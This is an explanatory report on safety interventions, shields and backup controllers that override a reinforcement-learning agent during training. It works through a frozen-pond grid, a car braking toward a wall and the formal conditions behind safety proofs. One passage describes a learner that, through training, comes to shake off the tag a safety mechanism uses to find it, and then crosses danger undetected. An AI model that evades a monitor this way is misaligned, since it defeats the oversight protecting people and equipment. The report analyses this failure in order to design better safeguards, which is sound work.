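# Interventions that override a learning agent to keep it safe, and what their guarantees assume

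## Trial-and-error learning and the idea of an override

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being given a list of correct moves. Each try receives a numerical score, and over many tries the program shifts toward behaviour that scores higher. Engineers train walking robots, drones and self-driving cars this way, but a bad try can break the machine or hurt someone. One remedy is a mechanism that takes over when danger is near and puts the learning system somewhere safe. Training wheels on a child's bicycle, stall prevention in an aircraft and emergency brakes in a car play a similar role. It is possible to say fairly exactly how much safety such a mechanism can guarantee, but this requires defining some terms first.

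### A pond with one hole

This report uses "learner" for the program in training, which the literature also calls an agent, student or task policy. One example is a learner on a frozen pond of fifteen squares.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | | | | |
| **2** | | | | | |
| **1** | start | | hole | | goal |

The rules come from Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), who trained learners on a larger pond of this kind in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*. At each move the learner picks one of four directions. It goes that way with probability 0.8 and slides to each side with probability 0.1. If it moves into the bank, it stays where it is. The learner gains 6 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for every other move, and falling into the hole ends the attempt.

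The *state* $s$ is the learner's situation, here its square. The *action* $a$ is the direction it picks. The *transition probabilities* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For heading east from C2, they are 0.8 for D2, 0.1 for C3 and 0.1 for the hole. The *reward* $r$ is the score for a single move. An *episode* is one run from the start until the goal, the hole or a time limit. A *policy* $\pi$ is the learner's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the learner got there.

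Most reinforcement learning algorithms repeat the cycle described in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026): observe the state, apply an action, and observe the next state and the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. The learner doesn't know the transition probabilities or the rewards at the start. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning* points out, it finds out the immediate reward and the next state after each action, but not which action would have been best in the long run, so it has to try the alternatives.

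A learner left to itself falls into the hole at C1 because, until it has done so, it has no evidence that C1 differs from any other square. Even once it knows where the hole is, it still has to choose a route around it. The shortest takes six moves and passes over C2, where every step east carries a one in ten chance of a fall. A route along row 3 takes eight moves and avoids the squares next to the hole unless the learner slips. To find out which route yields more reward, the learner has to try both, probably many times.

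On a ten-by-ten pond with many holes, Turchetta and colleagues counted an average of about 3,076 failures per learner over 110,000 unprotected training steps. Such failures do no harm in a simulator, but a fall can damage a physical robot, and resetting the robot doesn't repair it. To address this problem, *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated walking robots a recovery controller that takes over whenever the robot leaves a designated safe region. Compared with a standard learning algorithm, this cut training falls by a factor of 21 to 255, depending on the robot, with no loss in final reward.

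The recovery controller had to exist before training began. Some such outside contribution is unavoidable because, as Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, nobody can certify any policy as safe without prior knowledge of how the system behaves.

### What "safe" can mean

Let $D$ be the set of unsafe states, which the learner must not enter. In the pond example, $D$ contains only C1. "Must not enter" can mean requirements of quite different strength.

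The most common demand limits the *expected number* of violations. It turns the problem into a constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \mathbb{1}(s_t \in D)\Big] \le \kappa$$

Here $H$ is the length of an episode, and $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the right-hand sum counts visits to unsafe states. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the random slips on the ice and the policy's random choices of action. The budget $\kappa$ (kappa) is the highest average number of violations per episode that the designer will accept.

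A different demand limits the *probability* that an episode contains any violation at all:

$$\Pr_{\pi}\big(s_t \in D \text{ for some } t\big) \le \delta$$

The strictest demand sets $\delta = 0$: no violation, ever.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations, so limiting the expected number to $\kappa = 0.01$ also keeps the probability at or below 0.01. The reverse does not hold. If a robot arm enters a forbidden zone in one run out of a hundred and stays there for fifty steps, its violation probability is 0.01 but its expected count is 0.5. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise note for robots in general that a well-chosen cost limit can imply a probability limit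 but is not equivalent to it. On the pond the two coincide, because a fall ends the episode and the count can only be 0 or 1. With $\kappa = 0$ all the demands are equivalent, because a count that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one.

A policy can meet a limit on average damage and still exceed it in many episodes, if the limit is above zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which the action "left" brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, and "right" stops both. If damage may not exceed 5 in any episode, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If damage may not exceed 5 *on average*, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. This policy meets the limit exactly, but a short calculation shows that about 13 episodes in 100 take more than 10 units of damage.

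Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, place expected-cost limits in the lowest of three levels of safety, where the method only encourages the system to respect the constraint. The middle level satisfies the constraint with a stated probability, and the highest guarantees it. The appropriate level depends on how serious a violation would be. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard limits where a single violation is catastrophic, as with collisions in traffic or voltage limits in a power grid, and accepts soft limits in simulation or where the system can recover. Hard limits require accurate models and lead to cautious behaviour.

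### Safe while learning, safe afterwards

Each of these formulas describes a single policy, but a learner executes thousands of policies in the world before it reaches its final one. Vignola and colleagues therefore define safety during learning as a condition on every policy along the way: the policy used in episode $n$ must respect the limit, for every $n$. They note that most algorithms for constrained decision processes respect the limit only once they have converged, and may break it before then. Even a learner that always meets the condition can fail many times over a long training run. At $\kappa = 0.01$, it may fall a hundred times in ten thousand episodes.

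A learner trained with a protective mechanism can be safe in two senses. *Safety during learning* means that the learner enters no unsafe state while it trains under the mechanism's protection. *Safety after removal* means that the finished learner stays within its safety limit when it acts alone. Neither property implies the other, so each needs its own proof. For example, a child may ride with training wheels for a month without falling and then fall on the day they are removed, while another child may fall often while learning and ride well afterward.

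### The intervention

Turchetta and colleagues based their method, CISR, on how a parent teaches a child to ride a bicycle. The parent first fits training wheels, later runs behind ready to catch the child, and finally lets go. The parent needs to recognise when the child is about to fall but does not need to know how to ride. CISR's automatic teacher likewise needs no policy for the learner's task, although whoever designs its tools may need some rough knowledge of how the system behaves near danger.

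They define an *intervention* as a pair $\langle D_i, T_i \rangle$. $D_i$ is a set of *trigger states*, the states in which intervention number $i$ takes over. $T_i$ is the *reset distribution*: for each trigger state $s$, it gives the probabilities $T_i(s' \mid s)$ with which the learner ends up in each state $s'$ outside $D_i$. For training wheels, the trigger states are those in which the bicycle leans past a certain angle, and the reset returns it to upright. (Turchetta and colleagues also count knee and elbow guards as an intervention. Guards fit the definition badly, since they put the child nowhere. What they do is make some falls harmless, which amounts to shrinking the set of unsafe states.)

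A learner that trains under an intervention no longer experiences the original environment. It experiences this one:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } s \notin D_i \\ T_i(s' \mid s) & \text{if } s \in D_i \end{cases}$$

$$r_i(s, a, s') = 0 \quad \text{if } s \in D_i \text{ and } s' \notin D_i$$

The override changes nothing outside the trigger states. Inside them, the learner still picks an action, but the action does not affect the next state, and the learner receives no reward or penalty for that step.

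On the pond, let the trigger states be the hole and the three squares that border it, so that $D_i = \{\text{C1}, \text{B1}, \text{D1}, \text{C2}\}$, and let the reset always return the learner to the start, so that $T_i(\text{A1} \mid s) = 1$ for every trigger state. A learner on B2 heads east and arrives on C2. Whichever direction it picks next, it then observes that it is on A1 with a reward of 0. Whether an intervention always keeps the learner out of the hole depends on how $D_i$ relates to $D$ and to the transition probabilities. Enlarging $D_i$ can make the pond impossible to cross. If it included every square within two moves of the hole, it would cover the start, the goal and all of column C. Sextro and Loos, in *An Interactive Introduction to Curriculum Induction*, found the same problem on a larger map, where triggers within two squares of danger can make the task unsolvable.

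The zero reward has an odd side effect. An ordinary step on the pond costs 0.01, so a rescue is slightly cheaper than a step. A reset to the start at least wastes the learner's time; a gentler reset might leave it with every reason to lean on the help. Turchetta and colleagues assume that the help will be gone after training, as with motion-capture equipment that never leaves the laboratory. They therefore give the learner a second budget, $\tau_i$, on the expected number of times it enters a trigger state:

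$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \mathbb{1}(s_t \in D_i)\Big] \le \tau_i$$

where the average is over episodes in the altered environment. During training the learning algorithm penalises the learner for exceeding this budget, even though the rescue itself is free.

### Overriding a state and correcting an action

Several familiar safety devices look like interventions but work differently. The simplest is a penalty for bad outcomes, which changes the reward but not the transition probabilities, so the learner finds out that the hole is bad by falling into it. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that soft constraints in general leave the learner free to explore every state and action, safe or not.

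Ending the episode after a failure also comes too late, because an intervention has to act before the learner enters $D$. A simulator that returns the learner to the start after each fall acts only once the learner is already in $D$, so it differs from the reset on the pond even though the two look the same. A real robot could already have broken a leg by then.

Switching the learner off can prevent harm in time, but it stops both the task and the learning. An intervention returns control to the learner afterwards, so the episode can continue. Switching off is also not always safe, since a drone will crash if its motors stop in mid-air.

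The most closely related method is the *shield*, also known as a safety filter, which checks each action the learner proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define it as a function that takes the history so far and the learner's choice, and returns either that choice or a different one. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, placed it either before the learner, where it removes unsafe actions from the learner's options, or after it, where it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Its valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds, and up to two litres a second can flow in, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The shield affects the water only by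 choosing among actions the valve could already take.

If the shield replaces action $a$ with $a'$, the next state still comes from the ordinary transition probabilities $P(\cdot \mid s, a')$. Under an intervention $i$, it comes from $T_i(\cdot \mid s)$, which does not depend on the learner's action and need not match the effect of any action available to the learner. For example, a parent can lift a toppling bicycle upright, which the rider cannot do by moving the handlebars. Turchetta and colleagues explicitly allow such resets.

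The devices also differ in how long they usually stay in place. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training because the learner may still choose unsafe actions. Other designers add a shield only after training, as Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) do in *Follow the STARs*.

The border between the two is not sharp. Daneshmand and colleagues treat the correction of a single action as a takeover that lasts one step, while their own recovery controller may act for many. In the pond, a shield that tolerates no risk qualifies as an intervention on C2 but not on B1. On C2 the only direction that cannot lead into the hole is north, so the shield always substitutes north. Whatever action the learner chose, it then lands on C3 with probability 0.8 and on B2 or D2 with probability 0.1 each, and none of those squares is a trigger state. On B1 the only safe direction is west, and with probability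 0.1 the learner slides into the bank and stays on B1. B1 is a trigger state, and a reset distribution must not leave the learner in one.

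## The conditions that make one intervention safe by itself

Some interventions keep every learner out of the unsafe states with certainty. Turchetta and colleagues give conditions for this in Proposition 2 of their paper. (Proposition 1 concerns safety after removal.) They require two things of an intervention $\langle D_i, T_i \rangle$:

- *Containment*: every unsafe state is also a trigger state, so $D \subseteq D_i$.
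- *No one-step entry*: from a state outside $D_i$, no action can lead directly into $D$. In symbols, $P(s' \mid s, a) = 0$ for every $s \notin D_i$, every action $a$ and every $s' \in D$.

The proof also uses a requirement that is already part of their definition of an intervention:

- *Landing*: the reset always puts the learner outside $D_i$, so $T_i(s' \mid s) = 0$ whenever $s$ and $s'$ are both trigger states.

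If all these conditions hold, a learner that trains under the intervention never enters an unsafe state. This is the strictest form of safety during learning, with a violation probability of exactly zero.

### The proof

The argument goes through an episode step by step. If the learner is outside $D$ at step $t$, it is either outside the trigger states or in a trigger state that is not unsafe.

If it is outside $D_i$, the environment responds to its action in the ordinary way, and no one-step entry means that the response cannot be a state in $D$. If it is in $D_i$ but not in $D$, the next state comes from the reset distribution. By landing, that state is outside $D_i$, and because $D_i$ contains all of $D$, it is outside $D$ too. Either way, a learner that is safe now is safe one step later. If it starts safe, it is therefore safe at step 1, hence at step 2, and so on to the end of the episode.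 Written as a bound, for a learner that starts outside $D$:

$$\Pr(s_t \in D \text{ for some } t \le H) \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \Pr(s_t \notin D \text{ and } s_{t+1} \in D) \;=\; 0$$

The inequality holds because a learner that ever enters $D$ must cross into it from outside at some step, and the proof has just shown that each such crossing has probability zero.

This argument holds however the learner picks its actions. The learner can move at random or head for the hole at every opportunity, and the algorithm can even change its policy in the middle of an episode. Proposition 2 is worded to cover only "an optimal student", but its proof starts from the set of all policies, including unsafe ones, so the word "optimal" can be dropped. Keeping it would make the result nearly useless, because a learner in training is not yet optimal.

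*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result for safety filters and states it more broadly. Its theorem covers any sequence of policies that any reinforcement learning algorithm produces during training.

If an intervention guarantees zero violations per episode, the total stays at zero however long training runs, whereas even a small positive budget per episode can add up. In their 2020 experiments on the ten-by-ten pond, Turchetta and colleagues trained learners under three interventions, whose trigger states extended one or two squares from the holes. None of the protected learners fell in during training, while the unprotected learners fell in thousands of times on average.

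### The smallest trigger set on the pond

On the small pond, with its single hole at C1, it is easy to find the trigger states that the proposition requires. Because the learner sometimes slides sideways, these are its chances of falling in on the next move:

| Square | north | east | south | west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| D1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
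| any other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three squares next to the hole has one safe direction. That does not excuse it from being a trigger state, because the condition has to hold for every action, and the learner may pick any of the other three. The diagonal neighbours B2 and D2 can stay out of the set, since no single move from them reaches C1. The smallest valid trigger set is therefore {C1, B1, C2, D1}. In general it is

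$$D_{\min} = D \,\cup\, \{\, s : P(s' \mid s, a) > 0 \text{ for some action } a \text{ and some } s' \in D \,\}$$

Every set that satisfies both containment and no one-step entry includes $D_{\min}$. Larger sets satisfy them too, so a designer who is unsure about a square can add it without losing safety, as long as the reset still has a square to put the learner on. Adding squares leaves the learner less of the pond to move in.

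The conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Suppose the designer adds C3 to the trigger states, removes D1, and has every reset return the learner to the start at A1. The "no one-step entry" condition then fails at D1, because the learner could fall in from there. The learner is still safe because it can never get past column C to reach D1, but it can't reach the goal either.

### What each condition contributes

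The "no one-step entry" condition ensures that the mechanism acts before the learner enters an unsafe state. Without it, the trigger set could be just {C1}. That set contains every unsafe state, and the reset from C1 lands outside the set, but the mechanism would act only after the learner had entered C1. If the designer leaves out only C2, a learner that picks its directions at random enters C1 on a quarter of its moves from C2.

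The condition of no one-step entry is easy to overlook. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) summarises CISR in an appendix and lists containment among CISR's requirements, but leaves out this condition. An intervention that meets only the listed requirements may provide no protection.

Where the intervention puts the learner also matters. If a crane lifts the learner off the trigger squares but sometimes sets it down on C1, choosing the trigger states correctly does not keep it safe.

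Containment requires every unsafe state to be a trigger state, so a reset that ends outside the trigger states also ends outside the unsafe states. Suppose we remove the hole from the trigger set, leaving {B1, C2, D1}. The learner still cannot get past these three squares on its own, but a crane could carry it from C2 straight into the hole and still satisfy landing, which only requires the reset to end outside the trigger states. The proof uses containment only to rule out this failure.

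It is simpler to require directly what the proof needs. A learner that starts outside $D$ never enters $D$ if

1. every reset lands outside $D$, and
2. no action in a state outside both $D$ and $D_i$ can lead into $D$ in one step.

The same proof works with fewer moving parts. (The second requirement leaves out the unsafe states themselves because the hole, if it is not a trigger state, would otherwise count as a state from which the learner can "enter" the hole by staying in it. The learner is never there, so this is harmless.)

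The revised version also covers more devices, because a reset may now end in another trigger state. One example is the shield that always sends the learner west from B1. The original definition doesn't count this shield as an intervention, because the learner sometimes slides into the bank and stays on B1. The revised conditions show why the learner still can't fall in. However, they don't guarantee that the learner will get control back, so a reset that moves it between B1 and D1 forever would be safe but useless.

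Making unsafe states trigger states can still help in practice. If some other assumption fails and the learner enters $D$, the mechanism can at least take it out again, which is useful when the harm grows with the time spent there.

### What the proposition takes for granted

Even if a designer verified all of these conditions on paper, the learner could still fall in, because the mathematics assumes that the mechanism knows where the learner is and moves it instantly. Proposition 2 does not list these idealisations as assumptions. Oh and colleagues are more explicit about some of the equivalent assumptions for safety filters, stating that every training episode starts in the safe set, the transition probabilities do not change over time, and a perfect filter exists.

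**A safe start.** The induction needs a safe initial state. If a simulator places the learner on a random square of the pond, one episode in fifteen starts in the hole. Starting on C2 is fine because the learner is reset immediately. Methods that rely on a backup controller also need that controller to be able to keep the learner safe from wherever it starts. *RECREG* (2026), which trains a task policy and a backup policy side by side, assumes that the backup policy can meet the safety requirement from every initial state. If a car starts at high speed one metre from a wall, an instantaneous reset would prevent a crash, but braking would not.

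**The list of unsafe states must be correct.** Suppose the ice on C3 is too thin to hold the learner and the designer doesn't know it. The trigger states around C1 leave C3 as the only way across the pond, so every learner that reaches the goal has to step on it. The intervention then steers learners toward a danger that some of them might have avoided by crossing at C2.

**Exact sensing.** If the mechanism's position sensor reads B2 when the learner is on C2, the mechanism does not take over, and the learner may slide into the hole on its next move. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that existing shields either assume perfect perception or need a mathematical model of how the sensor readings arise. In their example, an aircraft steering along a taxiway uses a neural network to estimate its position from camera images.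 They have the network output a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield permits an action only if it is acceptable for every position in the set.

On the pond, the same caution stops the learner from crossing. If the sensor may be off by one square, the mechanism has to take over whenever the reading is within one square of a trigger state, which covers every square within two moves of the hole. Only the accuracy of the mechanism's sensors matters here. In one of their 2020 experiments, Turchetta and colleagues gave the learner noisy position readings while the teacher worked from exact ones.

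**A reset that always works.** The proposition assumes that the reset always happens, and the reset distribution describes where the learner ends up. A crane that jams once in a hundred lifts will at some point leave the learner on C2 to make its own next move. The risk is larger when the rescuer is still learning. *RECREG* describes how, if the shield wrongly lets unsafe actions through early in training, the task policy may get stuck proposing unsafe actions that earn a high reward, unless the designer adds a correction.

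In experiments, the number of failures depended heavily on the quality of the intervention. In 2020 Turchetta and colleagues also trained learners to land a simulated spacecraft, using two interventions that took over according to the craft's position, tilt and speed. Unprotected learners failed about 1,251 times each during training, while learners under the two interventions failed on average 0.9 and 3.5 times. Because the proposition is a theorem, these remaining failures mean that at least one of its conditions or hidden premises did not hold in the lander experiment.

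Oh and colleagues have since compared two filters on a simulated car that had to stay within a wall and, in one of two tasks, also avoid pillars. The first filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. It let through no violations in five training runs on each task. The second used a neural network to estimate whether the situation was safe. It let through some violations, but fewer than either of the two unfiltered methods tested.

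**A reset that takes one step.** The proposition assumes that the learner returns from C2 to the start in a single jump, so it leaves out everything that can go wrong on the way. Without a crane, the mechanism would have to drive the learner back with ordinary moves. If the first move from C2 were west, the learner would slide south into the hole with probability 0.1.

**Unchanging dynamics.** Proposition 2 uses one fixed $P$ but needs less than that, because the no-one-step-entry condition depends only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are. If the ice gets slicker and the chance of sliding to each side rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the same four trigger squares remain valid. They are no longer valid if the wind picks up and can carry the learner two squares at once, because a learner heading south from C3 may pass over C2 and land in the hole before the mechanism acts. Checking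 too rarely causes a similar problem. If a drone flies at ten metres per second and the mechanism checks its position once a second, the drone can cross a forbidden zone five metres deep without being inside it at any check.

**The learner must not be able to affect the trigger.** If the mechanism locates the learner by a radio tag on its back, and the learner has an action that shakes the tag off, it can then cross C2 undetected. The learner doesn't have to "want" this, because training can produce the behaviour. The training method penalises the learner for entering trigger states too often, and if the tag also supplies that count, a learner without a tag appears never to enter any. The algorithm will then reinforce whatever action removed the tag. A more complete model would reveal the problem by treating "on C2 with the tag" and "on C2 without the tag" as different states. The mechanism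 does not take over in the state without the tag, and one step from there leads into the hole, so the "no one-step entry" condition fails. The proposition is still true, but the designer has applied it to the wrong set of states.

### Whether anyone can build such an intervention

People disagree most about whether real interventions can meet the proposition's conditions. Turchetta and colleagues present CISR as avoiding many impractical assumptions of earlier work. The teacher, the program that selects interventions, does not need to know how the environment works.

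Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper in 2020, disagreed about whether it is realistic to assume that interventions can always save the learner. One thought this was a strong assumption in practice, and that such interventions would be hard to engineer by hand without intimate knowledge of the task. The same reviewer asked how a teacher or designer who does not know the dynamics could find a set $D_i$ that "blankets" $D$. Another complained that the paper did not discuss whether the assumption was feasible. A third thought the interventions could probably be built in many applications.

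In their reply, Turchetta and colleagues argued that the assumption can hold in reality, citing stall prevention in aircraft and collision avoidance, which they described as nearly absolutely safe. They added that when interventions are less reliable, the learner is still as safe in training as the interventions allow. They also said that the teacher needs no model of the environment, because it only applies ready-made controllers in states fixed beforehand. The controllers' designer may need to know the local dynamics around dangerous states, but they considered this far less demanding than knowing the dynamics everywhere.

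The reviewer's argument about $D_i$ is stronger. The condition that rules out one-step entry is a statement about the transition probabilities, so somebody has to know enough about them to check it. The aviation examples also depend on such knowledge, because engineers design stall prevention using detailed knowledge of how the aircraft flies. CISR still requires this knowledge, but from the designer instead of the teacher.

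The designer may need only a little local knowledge. To draw the trigger set on the pond, a designer needs to know where the hole is and that a single move carries the learner at most one square, never diagonally. The designer doesn't need to know the slip probabilities, the rewards, the position of the goal or the state of the ice on the far side. Rough knowledge is enough if its errors don't leave a necessary square out of the trigger set. A designer who wrongly believes that diagonal slips are possible will add B2 and D2, which is safe and still leaves a route along row 3. If the designer wrongly believes that sideways slips are impossible, the set will still include the three squares next to the hole, since the learner can walk into it from each of them. But a designer who underestimates how far a gust can carry the learner will draw the set too small.

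This knowledge is harder to get from data alone. If a thousand recorded moves from a square never ended in the hole, the true chance of a fall could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level. No finite number of harmless moves proves that a fall is impossible, though a physical limit on the learner's speed might. Collecting the data can also be dangerous, since the informative moves are those made close to the hole.

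*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses existing data from earlier runs or a simulator to compute a range of plausible values for each transition probability. It then builds a shield that remains safe under the worst of these values, because errors in single estimates can invalidate a shield's guarantee. In the paper's experiments, these robust shields met the safety requirement, while shields built from single estimates could violate it. The robust shields' guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty.

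The objection to Proposition 2 applies to most of the field, not only to CISR. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls knowledge of the safety-relevant dynamics a strong assumption, but one that most shielding methods make. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say that this requirement is seldom met in practice. Sootla and colleagues consider it nearly impossible for a learner to avoid all violations without a model of its environment. They observe that methods that do eliminate violations typically rely on strong assumptions, such as partial knowledge of the dynamics or a safe initial policy. The useful question is therefore how much prior knowledge a method needs and who has to supply it.

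The NeurIPS reviewer also objected that many of the resets amount to teleporting the learner to a safe place, although the paper says that the teacher cannot violate the dynamics. Teleporting describes the experiments well. On the ten-by-ten pond, one intervention moves the learner back to the start in a single step. In the landing task, the reset simultaneously changes the spacecraft's position and sets its speed and tilt to zero.

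Turchetta and colleagues replied that the teacher must be able to bring about a reset with its own actions, as a parent does when righting a bicycle. The reviewer then wrote that the reply had addressed most of the concerns, and all the paper's reviewers eventually supported publication.

The reply explains how a reset can be physically possible, but it drops the one-step premise, because the teacher may need a whole sequence of actions to carry out the reset. A real spacecraft in a fast descent keeps falling while its engines slow it down, so trigger states that reach only one step out from the ground would be much too close to it.

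## When a reset takes time

Without a crane, the mechanism has to get the learner out of danger by braking, climbing or steering, which only works if it starts early enough. For a car approaching a wall, the one-step condition triggers the manoeuvre far too late.

### A car and a wall

A car drives at 10 m/s straight at a wall. The learner works the accelerator and can speed the car up by 2 m/s². Every 0.1 seconds a safety mechanism measures the car's distance and speed, and either leaves the learner in control or applies the brakes, which slow the car by 5 m/s². The unsafe states are those in which the car has run into the wall. (A car that stops with its bumper just touching the wall counts as safe.)

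Between two checks the car covers at most

$$10 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.1^2 = 1.01 \text{ m}.$$

Suppose the mechanism takes over when the car is 1.01 m or less from the wall. A car farther away can't hit the wall before the next check, whatever the learner does, so the condition of no one-step entry holds. That would be enough if a crane did the reset, but not if the car has to brake. Stopping from 10 m/s within 1.01 m takes a deceleration of $10^2/(2 \times 1.01)$, or about 50 m/s², which is ten times what this car can manage, so it hits the wall at about 9.5 m/s.

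The right distance follows from the worst case that the checks allow. At one check the car is just outside the trigger distance, so the learner keeps control and accelerates. By the next check the car has covered 1.01 m and reached 10.2 m/s. Only then do the brakes come on, and they need $10.2^2/(2 \times 5) = 10.40$ m to stop it. The mechanism therefore has to take over at 1.01 + 10.40 = 11.41 m. For a speed $v$, an acceleration $a$, brakes of strength $b$ and a time $\Delta t$ between checks, the trigger distance is

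$$v\,\Delta t + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\Delta t^2 + \frac{(v + a\,\Delta t)^2}{2b}.$$

If the brakes respond only after a delay, the distance covered during the delay comes on top.

| Brakes | Delay | Until the next check | During the delay | While braking | Trigger distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | none | 1.01 m | 0 m | 10.40 m | 11.41 m |
| 5 m/s² | 0.2 s | 1.01 m | 2.04 m | 10.40 m | 13.45 m |
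| 4 m/s² | none | 1.01 m | 0 m | 13.01 m | 14.02 m |

The middle row applies only if the engine stops pulling as soon as the mechanism takes over. If it pulls until the brakes take effect, the distance rises to 14.33 m. If a designer has set the trigger at 11.41 m and overlooked the delay, or overrated the brakes by 1 m/s², the worst case is a crash at roughly 4.5 m/s.

Speed matters more than either of these. At 5 m/s the trigger distance is 3.21 m, and at 20 m/s it is 42.81 m. The trigger states are therefore pairs of a distance and a speed, and a mechanism that measures only distance has to use the trigger distance for the car's top speed.

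### Recoverable states

A car travelling at 10 m/s, 9 m from the wall, will hit it even with full braking, because it needs 10 m to stop. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of such mechanisms, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) count a state like this as unsafe, even though it isn't itself a failure. They give the example of a drone flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

A state is *recoverable* for a given backup controller if the controller, starting from that state, always keeps the system out of the unsafe states. If the backup controller brakes fully until the car stops, the recoverable states are those in which the distance $x$ and speed $v$ satisfy $x \ge v^2/10$.

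Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of recoverable states. If braking saves the car from where it is now, it also saves it from wherever the braking car will be a moment later, so the backup controller never takes the car out of $\mathcal{R}$. Control theorists call a set $\Omega$ *controlled-invariant* if some policy $\pi$ can keep the system inside it for ever:

$$f(s, \pi(s)) \in \Omega \quad \text{for every } s \in \Omega,$$

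where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. In environments with chance, such as the pond, Oh and colleagues require every state that can follow with positive probability to lie in $\Omega$. If a controlled-invariant set contains no unsafe state, the system can stay safe from anywhere inside it.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) states this definition too weakly. It requires only that some action lead from each state in the set to a state that violates no constraint, not that the action lead back into the set. A car 2 m from the wall at 10 m/s meets this requirement because it can't reach the wall in 0.1 seconds, but it still crashes. This is the same mistake as triggering at 1.01 m.

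On the pond, every square except the hole is recoverable, because even the squares next to the hole have a safe direction. A trigger set one step deep therefore works there even without a crane, as long as the mechanism picks the right moves. The car has momentum, so it can be in a state where it hasn't crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing.

### The conditions restated

The earlier safety conditions carry over once the mechanism guards the edge of the recoverable states instead of the edge of the unsafe ones. A learner never enters $D$ if

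1. every episode starts in a recoverable state,
2. no action in a recoverable state outside the trigger set can lead out of $\mathcal{R}$ in one step, and
3. from the moment the mechanism takes over until it returns control, only the backup controller chooses the actions.

The earlier induction still works with $\mathcal{R}$ as the set that the system never leaves, however many steps the manoeuvre takes. The second condition keeps the system in $\mathcal{R}$ while the learner acts, and the backup controller keeps it there the rest of the time.

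A drone can still cross a forbidden zone between two checks. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) therefore records in the new state whether the motion touched the failure set on the way, so that a violation in the middle of an action counts.

With $\mathcal{R}$, the designer must know not only how far the learner can get in a single move, but also how the machine behaves under the backup controller for the whole manoeuvre, which takes about two seconds for the car. The designer needs this extra knowledge for only one controller, and can choose which one.

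### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

Engineers call this arrangement a *simplex architecture*. A simple controller that they can verify stands behind a complicated one that they can't, and a switch moves control from one to the other. Hamilton and colleagues write the rule for the switch as

$$\text{executed action} = \begin{cases} \text{the learner's action} & \text{if the predicted next state is in } \mathcal{R} \\ \text{the backup controller's action} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

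The untrusted controller can be a neural network or a human pilot. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety mechanism doesn't become harder to check as the untrusted controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the check when that controller changes. This suits a learner, whose policy keeps changing during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses the same separation, with a safety proof that relies on the backup controller and an analysis of uncertainty, not on the learned policy. The analysis is often easier if the backup controller has a simple form, such as a linear rule.

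The designer must also decide when the learner gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *unlatched* mechanisms, which return control as soon as the triggering condition no longer holds, from *latched* ones, which wait for a separate release condition, such as a completed manoeuvre. Both are safe under the restated conditions, but the car behaves very differently under each. If the mechanism takes over at 11.4 m and 10 m/s, one step of braking leaves the car 10.43 m from the wall at 9.5 m/s, just outside the trigger set for that speed. An unlatched mechanism returns control at once, the learner accelerates, and a tenth of a second later the brakes come on again. This rapid switching, or chatter, wears out machinery. A latched mechanism could keep braking until the car stops, but this would interrupt the learner for longer.

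### Three ways to find the recoverable set

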